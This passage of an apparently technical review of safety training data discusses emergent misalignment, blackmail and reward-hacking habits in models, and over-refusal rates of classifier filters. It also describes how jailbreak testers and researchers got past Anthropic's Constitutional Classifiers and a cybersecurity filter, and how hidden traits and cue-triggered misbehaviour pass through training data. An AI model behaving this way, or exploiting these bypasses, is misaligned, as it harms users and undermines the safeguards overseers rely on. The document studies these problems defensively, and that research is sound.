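Arguably, none of these tests is very far from the training data. The hidden benchmark for power seeking consists of other games from a collection the agents were already working on, and the one for privacy comes from a benchmark they had also used. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden tests for failures with the same underlying cause as the original one. They argue, for example, that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but a developer who wants an honest model needs to test for both kinds of lying.

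Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their benchmarks may share features with the traits they trained. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few general tendencies influence many kinds of behaviour. Their data gives the hypothesis limited support. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between pairs of alignment benchmarks was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but very weak. Training a shared tendency may improve many scores, but a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another, and probably weaker evidence of good behaviour in a situation that nobody has tested.

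Another concern is that Anthropic's study used Claude models to propose the methods, check the code, run the audits and grade them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that models with shared weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes, and that optimisation concentrates errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. This is convincing where fixed rules determine the score, but less so where another language model does. OpenAI's use of many independently built benchmarks with different graders protects better against related mistakes, though it can't rule out one that several share.

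Neither study resolves the objection about unknown slices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They propose training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier models, so that researchers can build tests in time.

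## Constitutional Classifiers: a short list of rules and a large synthetic dataset

All the datasets described so far change the model itself. A developer can also put filters around a model to block harmful requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic. People wrote roughly two pages of rules, and a language model turned them into a very large training set for the filters. The filters stopped most attacks, but testers later got past them in ways that more data of the same kind could not have fully prevented.

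The team turned to filters partly because of disappointing early experiments, in which they trained a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded. The resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

"Constitutional Classifiers" focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in some subject. An amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct answers and could not tell which ones were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked on one question in ten would be of little use.

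### From two pages of rules to a training set

A classifier constitution lists the kinds of content a filter should block or allow. It is a different document from Claude's constitution, which served as training text in the blackmail experiments.

The example that Sharma and colleagues published concerns chemical weapons. Its short list of forbidden content covers obtaining, making, preparing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The list of allowed content has well over a hundred short phrases. Some describe everyday chemistry, such as that of baking, and others describe unrelated requests, such as gardening advice. The list even includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this filter is meant to block only chemical weapons content. Several allowed phrases share words with the forbidden list. For instance, "scaling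 up production" is forbidden for controlled chemicals, so the allowed list mentions scaling up agriculture.

The prototype's training data came from four sources:

1. **Generation.** A model with no training to refuse wrote requests covering all the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. **Augmentation.** The team multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or adding known jailbreaks, often in combination.
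3. **Automated attacks.** A model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones, including long conversations.
4. **The harmless pool.** Contractors supplied ordinary requests, so that the filters would learn what normal use looks like.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model wrote 100 requests for each of 100 rules, and augmentation produced 20 versions of each request, the dataset would contain 200,000 examples. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security and describe the real amount only as "vast".

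Many of the automated attacks got answers that had little to do with the original harmful question, and training on these attacks made the filters worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped with those an unguarded model would have given. They balanced these with harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the selected attacks and harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training examples.

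The later version used neither, because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the distinction. Xue and colleagues had reduced over-refusal with harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. That approach seems to work only when someone can clearly tell whether each request is harmless or harmful.

Adding examples generated from the list of allowed content also improved the filters' robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the contractors' harmless pool. These examples help because a filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. If harmless requests reliably score low, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without blocking more ordinary users.

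### Judging an answer before it is finished

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output filter can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. Training minimises

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | t₁ … tₖ))

with the sum running over every position *k* in the answer. Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. L_next is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which discourages the filter from losing its general grasp of language, and λ sets its weight. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, harmful information got out before the output filter stopped the answer in 1.17% of cases.

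### The prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the testers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model's answer, no report succeeded on more than five.

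The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks this much is hard to get past, so the prototype's performance against attackers is weak evidence about any version that people would be willing to use.

The count of partial successes is uncertain too. Many of the best reports relied on vague rewordings or very long answers, which earned points from the automatic grader without giving much dangerous information. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but only because a software fault, which no training data could have prevented, released up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

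### A version that people could use

The team built the later version with the chemical weapons rules, a smaller and cheaper model for the filters, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. They tested it on about 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account of the work. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts alone and 95% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant.

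The test set included 5,681 held-out attempts, which used disguises that the training augmentation did not. Some were entirely new, and others targeted the filters specifically. This is a stronger test than most of those described so far. However, all the attempts were versions of the same ten questions, so they were new in form but not in subject. The team also chose the filters' thresholds partly by how many attempts in the jailbreak dataset the filters caught, which probably makes the 95% figure slightly too high.

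The output filter did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar kinds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the more unusual disguises confused Claude, and that its muddled answers looked more suspicious. So a test of strange new attacks can be easier for the filter than a test of old attacks that let the model answer well.

The filters raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on average, but a working chemist would have found the system much more obstructive. The filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for experts. In real users' conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones that caught the same share of attacks.

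In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that filtered chemical weapons content. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, about as much effort as had failed against the prototype. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out.

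### Where more data helped

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of scale by fixing the share of harmless requests that a filter could wrongly block and counting how many attacks it caught. Filters generally caught more attacks when they had more training data, more kinds of augmentation or a larger underlying model. The augmentation experiment used only a quarter of the full training text, so variety seems to have helped even without more text.

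This looks very different from LIMA, whose performance levelled off after a couple of thousand training examples, and from the models that learned to refuse from just ten. Those models probably only had to bring out a response they could already give. A filter has to learn exactly where one developer has drawn a line and keep applying it when people look for ways around it. Filters built from a base model even did better than filters built from a finished assistant, whose safety training had probably taught it to treat a wider range of subjects as harmful.

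### What half an exchange cannot reveal

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two classes of attack that the original design did not reliably catch. In one, the request was not recognisably harmful until the model began to respond. In the other, the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request.

Such tricks also make the model less capable. On expert science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

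The original output filter read only the answer. Suppose a model replies "Thursday, any time after nine". That is harmless if the user asked when the dentist is free, but not if the user asked when the neighbours will be out so that he can burgle their house. A filter that reads only the reply has to treat both cases in the same way. Its lowest possible error rate is

Σ min[P(answer and harmful), P(answer and harmless)]

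with the sum running over all possible answers. Imagine that 1,000 users receive this reply, 990 about the dentist and 10 about a burglary. The filter can allow all of them and make 10 mistakes, or block all of them and make 990. A million more examples would give it a more precise estimate that 1% of such replies are harmful, but they would not show which ones. Extra data can bring a filter closer to its lowest possible error rate, but only extra information can lower that rate.

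The argument applies less strictly to the input filter, which receives everything the attacker writes. In principle, it could predict the model's response and block the request. But this is difficult for a model smaller than the one it protects, and a filter that can read the response doesn't need to predict it.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. They made it without special training, by taking their usual input filter, trained on the usual kind of synthetic data, and giving it the answers as well. This suggests that the weakness was mainly in the design, not the data. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output filter. Running it took about 50% more compute than running the old pair.

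### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, the team again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old design, or 18.7 per million, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 8.8 per million. Anthropic describes this as cutting successful attempts by more than half.

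With so few vulnerabilities, chance could easily produce such a difference. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries. If both designs were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of turning up there, so we would expect between three and four. The probability of two or fewer is

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

where P(k) = C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, and C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15. A split at least this favourable to the new design would therefore occur about one time in four even if it were no better than the old one.

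The numbers are too small to show whether the two designs are equally good. If the exchange classifier had halved the rate, testers would have found about two vulnerabilities, as they did. A 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about a twentieth of the old rate to about twice the old rate.

Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats queries as independent. Someone who notices a promising weakness may send hundreds of variations on it, and one skilled tester can find several vulnerabilities. The effective sample size may be closer to the number of different ideas people tried than to the number of queries. The two designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the filters matter far more than the model.

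Attack times support the same conclusion, but they are also weak evidence. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

### Making the filters cheap

The team then tried to reduce the cost. In a two-stage version, a small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter, which makes the decision. In the final version, a probe takes the place of the small filter. Like the probe that Yin and colleagues used to study refusals, it reads the model's internal state, which the model has to compute anyway. In live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system combined its score with the larger filter's:

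final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The table compares the four systems. The last column sets the cost of the old design at 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per million | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
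| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The three newer systems all evaluate each answer together with its request. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the old design, a split this favourable would occur about one time in 22. This is better evidence than the first comparison alone, but the systems used different models, and the team replaced half the questions and raised the rewards for the later rounds. The pooled queries are also no more independent than before.

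The final version has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Even if its true rate equaled the exchange classifier's measured rate, testers would find at most one vulnerability in that many hours about half the time.

The choice of testers also mattered. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that made the two-stage version answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

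The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier figure is used. Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. However, Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. These refusals may affect scientists more than other users, since the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did.

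The benefit of synthetic data also has a limit. The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that more examples didn't help. A probe only weighs numbers that the model has already computed, so it has far fewer weights to adjust than a full language model and probably needs less data.

Even so, adding the probe to a filter stopped more attacks than adding a second filter. The probe and the filter had learned from the same data but tended to make different mistakes. The researchers measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data, which makes it less likely that the filter had only learned particular people's habits.

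### Changing the rules after release

Because the training data comes from the rules, a developer can change a filter's behaviour by editing a few pages of rules and regenerating the data. Anthropic did this in 2026 for Claude Fable 5. It had released the model in June with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that harmless requests triggered the filter, sometimes in the middle of a task.

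Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts and described the harmless uses in much more detail. It then produced new training data and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company also checked that the new filter still "generally" catches harmful requests and professional research that someone could misuse. It doesn't say how many of these the filter misses, so outsiders can't judge whether the change made the filter less safe.

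Retraining can also close a known gap. Soon after the June release, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's separate cybersecurity filter and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the company considered the bypass minor. It trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

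## Small datasets that teach something nobody intended

Most of the failures described so far came from something a dataset left out, but a small dataset can also teach a model something that none of its examples contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 answers to programming requests. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

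### Insecure code and general misbehaviour

In each training example, a user asked for help with a Python program and received code with a security flaw that the user had not requested and the answer did not mention. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate.

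*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that Betley and colleagues also built. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. So the flawed code alone did not seem to be enough to cause this, and the model may have been learning to act like an assistant that would put a flaw in someone's program without telling them.

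Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code both times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in four large models.

The misbehaviour also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early didn't work for the 12 models trained on reckless medical advice, which all became misaligned well before they had learned the task. But the test for misalignment in those models covered harm and safety, so it partly measured what they had learned directly from the advice.

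### A character from pretraining

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned in every subject, and training on correct ones did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch when checking data by eye.

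To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind LIS. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions and amplified each one to see whether it caused misbehaviour. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

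Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice about brakes, so training on such advice strengthens that character and makes the model more likely to say other things the character would say. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' suggestion that a model may fall back on fiction about hostile AIs in situations its safety training doesn't cover.

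Narrow data can also improve a model's general character, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they trained for good conduct, and it can quickly undo this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper says 120.) The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

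### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A repair can also look more complete than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

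Mixing in good examples from the start left a much bigger problem. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of questions with the Python instruction. A developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the good examples had solved the problem.

One of the original control datasets had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 behaved well on standard questions after training on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. But when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The effect varies between models, and GPT-4o hardly showed it.

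### Good examples that teach a bad habit

A careful reader could at least have recognised the insecure code in these experiments as flawed. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets of about 1,000 examples in which every answer was appropriate. The researchers removed the few examples that a judge model questioned. One set recommended keeping or sharing data where that is good practice, for instance so that other scientists can check a result. Before and after training, the researchers asked four small models about situations where keeping or sharing data would violate someone's privacy, such as when an app collects sensitive information. The share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.2% and 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%.

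Three general tests, including the standard questions for emergent misalignment, showed almost no change, so the failure would be easy to miss. It was caused entirely by examples that a reviewer would approve.

The researchers had made the privacy questions harder, and the questions closely resembled the training examples, so these rates don't estimate how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Rewording the questions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A milder version also appeared when the researchers trained models on 391 examples from Dolly, a public dataset, in which the model chooses between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you are worried about a flat tyre. These models were more likely to choose between groups of people, for example by naming a type of job applicant to avoid, than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

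Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably fix the privacy problem, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the models back to about their original rates. This is one of the clearest cases of a small, well-chosen set beating a larger one, though only someone who already suspected a privacy problem would have known to write those answers.

### Why deleting examples often fails

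In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that deleting the training examples that seem to teach a model an unwanted habit often works surprisingly badly. Google had good reason to expect this filtering to work for its Gemini models, because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of their safety-related behaviour to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning.

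The researchers studied two habits in detail: date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail, measured with a modified version of Anthropic's test. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, with answers written by other models, called teachers. When the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model had both habits. When the answers were the original Olmo ones, which other companies' models had written, both habits largely disappeared.

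The team then looked for small groups of prompts that caused the difference. They found 734 for date confusion, where one of the teachers' answers mentioned a date, and 540 for blackmail, where one of the answers involved role-play. The table shows the results of changing the answers to these prompts, which followed the same pattern for both habits.

| Answers to the small group of prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Unwanted habit |
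|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Deleted | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |

Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, while replacing their answers removed the habit. This is likely because replacement gives the model an alternative to learn, whereas after deletion it falls back on whatever it learns from the remaining Gemini answers.

The results are preliminary, and those for blackmail are more complicated than the table suggests. Nearly every group of prompts the team tested affected the blackmail rate, including a group of 89 refusals that made up less than 1% of the data. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. But after training on Olmo's answers, Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often and was less likely to act on it, so the training had changed more than its ability to notice.

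### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind considered seven reasons why a habit might survive filtering. In one piece of evidence, a third habit (expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong) depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the habit get past the filter | Still plausible |
| The model infers from all the answers what kind of assistant it is, including habits the filter removed | Still plausible, since date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers |
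| Training brings out a "Gemini" character learned in pretraining | Less likely in its simple form, because the three habits responded differently |
| The answers carry hidden traces of the teacher (subliminal learning) | Less likely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
| The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, which changed while the prompts stayed the same, but possible for distress |
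| Some prompts have a bad effect whatever the answer | The same as for prompts that don't cover the situation |
| Pretraining fixes the habit permanently | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, because new answers removed them |

Subliminal learning is the hardest of these for a human reader to detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. That copy became much more likely to prefer owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither language models nor the researchers could reliably find signs of the trait in the data.

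Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the first moves the second towards the first. The theorem fits their finding that the lists usually had no effect on a model that started from different weights. Google's teacher and student started from different weights, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain Gemini's habits.

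Ordinary prose can carry such traces too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal paraphrased other texts, and a second model was trained on the paraphrases. When the favourite was dolphins, the second model's preference for them rose by 19.1 percentage points if the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points if they contradicted the preference. Filtering out favourable mentions of dolphins would therefore not have prevented the increase.

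But the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to a model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. A developer that trains all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk from subliminal learning than the owl experiment suggests.

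### How clean examples can make flawed ones worse

Developers sometimes have to train on flawed examples. One precaution is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the flawed behaviour so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and acts normally without it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a dataset also contains clean examples.

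Researchers fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on 970 examples, varying the share that were flawed. The flawed examples had a system prompt saying that only passing mattered, and a response that exploited how a small task was graded. The clean examples had an ordinary system prompt and a normal response to a similar task. The table shows the share of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned.

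| Training data | With the prompt from the flawed examples | With the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 970 flawed examples | 6.7% | Close to the untrained model |
| 194 flawed and 776 clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time with the first prompt. Replacing four fifths of the flawed examples with clean ones therefore made the model worse, but only with the prompt that had accompanied the flaws. The rates with that prompt are somewhat high because the researchers took the worst point in each training run.

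In another experiment, the flawed set consisted of number lists for users with one particular name, written by a model told to speak German. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers trained a model on the same lists plus many ordinary ones for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained that name. They found similar effects with old-fashioned bird names and in a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the cause isn't limited to subliminal learning.

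Suppose you have eaten curry at only one restaurant and felt ill every time. You can't tell whether the curry or the restaurant is to blame, and you might reasonably blame the curry. If you then eat curry elsewhere and feel fine, you will blame the restaurant and avoid everything on its menu. From clean examples, the model likewise learns that the task is not responsible for the flawed behaviour, so the remaining explanation is the cue that came with it, such as a name or a system prompt.

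Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression, a calculation that divides the credit for an outcome between possible causes. In their model, the share of the unwanted trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the cue is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of flawed examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean examples involve unrelated tasks, to 1, if they involve the same task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the flaw to the task and to the cue, respectively. a is assumed to be much smaller than c, because the task takes up far more of each example than a short cue does.

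With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, a set of 5,000 flawed examples alone gives L = 0.03, so almost none of the trait appears. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.63, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03. The experimental results partly match this pattern. In the misalignment experiment, school mathematics problems as the clean data kept the rate at 6.0%, but general instructions raised it to 9.7%. The formula also doesn't explain why a large enough flawed set can sometimes transmit a trait without any clean data.

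Testing a suspicious batch separately may not reveal the danger. A developer who trained a trial model on the 970 flawed examples alone would have measured 6.7%, close to the untrained model's 4.3%, and might well have approved the examples for use in a larger dataset.

### What inspection can establish

Reading a dataset can reveal wrong or harmful answers, missing subjects, and phrases that appear only with one kind of answer. Good records can also show which model wrote the answers. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests keeping track of that model and testing it for unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's results support this: models trained by different teachers broadly followed their teachers' rates of blackmail and date confusion.

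Inspection is much worse at predicting how much an example will change a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed different fifths of a dataset that causes emergent misalignment. Removing the examples that a safety filter rated most harmful made no significant difference to the misalignment rate. Removing those with the highest measured influence on the misbehaviour cut the rate to about 40%, while removing those with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

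Only tests run after training on the complete mixture can show how the model's behaviour has changed. The tests need to include prompts that resemble each part of the training data, because plain questions did not reveal the effects of the insecure code or of the flawed examples mixed with clean ones. Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while misbehaviour showed up in tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers found that feature by studying misbehaviour they already knew about, and an unfamiliar problem might involve a different feature.

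None of this work shows how often an honestly curated safety dataset goes wrong. Most of the researchers built their data to produce the effect they were studying, and the blackmail scenario is highly contrived. Clarke and colleagues used models with four and eight billion parameters, and Bakman and colleagues used models with three to eight billion. Larger models could be less vulnerable, but insecure code produced emergent misalignment most consistently in the largest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

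## Designing tests that reach beyond the training data

Suppose a team has 2,400 safety examples, a release date three weeks away, and a model that takes about one GPU-hour (an hour on a single chip) to train on them. Tests drawn from the same source as the examples will mostly confirm behaviour the examples already cover. To learn how the model behaves outside that coverage, the team can map what the data covers, retrain with one category missing, retrain on part of the data, have another model search for failures, and check whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test. The map comes first because the other steps use it. The automated search should also start early because people have to read its results.

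### Mapping what the data covers

For most assistants, requests differ in at least seven ways that matter for safety: topic, phrasing, language, length, number of turns in the conversation, whether the model has tools, and whether the user states a harmful aim or only implies it. Bianchi and colleagues found that a change in phrasing alone was enough to weaken refusals. Their models learned to refuse harmful questions but complied more often with harmful instructions.

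Twelve topics, three languages and two options for each of the other five dimensions give 12 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,152 combinations, or about two training examples for each. Nobody could test them all properly in three weeks, but the team can check pairs, such as fraud in Spanish, or Spanish with tools. There are 226 pairs, and each example covers 21 of them. Testing pairs will miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

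Part of the map might look like this, with invented counts:

| Topic | Questions | Instructions | In Spanish | Several turns | With tools | Implied aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 110 | 130 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Malware | 6 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 150 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The lack of Spanish malware examples may be harmless, because the model could combine what it learned from malware examples in English and fraud examples in Spanish. The empty column for tools is more worrying, because no example on any topic shows the model how to behave when it has tools. Anthropic's safety data for the Claude 4 models had nearly the same gap.

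A language model can do most of the labelling if people check a sample. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) labelled their data this way in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained three open models, none with built-in safety training, on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using direct preference optimisation. Topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of those prompts, but 39% of the test prompts. On these topics, the models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% on the others.

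The number of training examples on a topic only roughly predicted its harmful answer rate. Fraud made up 2.5% of the training prompts and had a harmful answer rate of 36.2%, while child sexual abuse made up 0.9% and had a rate of zero. Not every gap required new data. When Kumar and colleagues trained on the same examples in stages, from easy to hard, the rate on the thinly covered topics fell to 7.5%.

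They sorted prompts by topic, not by language, so a team has to measure differences between languages separately. The simplest way is to translate the same few hundred requests, harmful and harmless, into each language and have a fluent speaker check the translations. Because the requests are identical, a higher unsafe rate in Spanish can't be due to harder subjects, though it could still be due to a judge model that is less accurate in Spanish.

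The team should also check how much its test prompts differ from the training data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the training data or from a benchmark, then calculated its AUC, the chance that it would rate a random benchmark prompt as more benchmark-like than a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three benchmarks, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. An AUC near 0.5 is a good reason to look for another test, but a high AUC doesn't prove that a test covers the right situations, because the classifier may have relied on differences in wording.

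### Leaving one category out

A gap in the map matters only if the model fails to generalise across it. To measure this for fraud, the team removes the fraud examples, trains again from the same starting point, and tests the new model on fraud. It then does the same for each of the other categories. The result for a category can be expressed as

transfer = (u₀ − u₁) / (u₀ − u₂)

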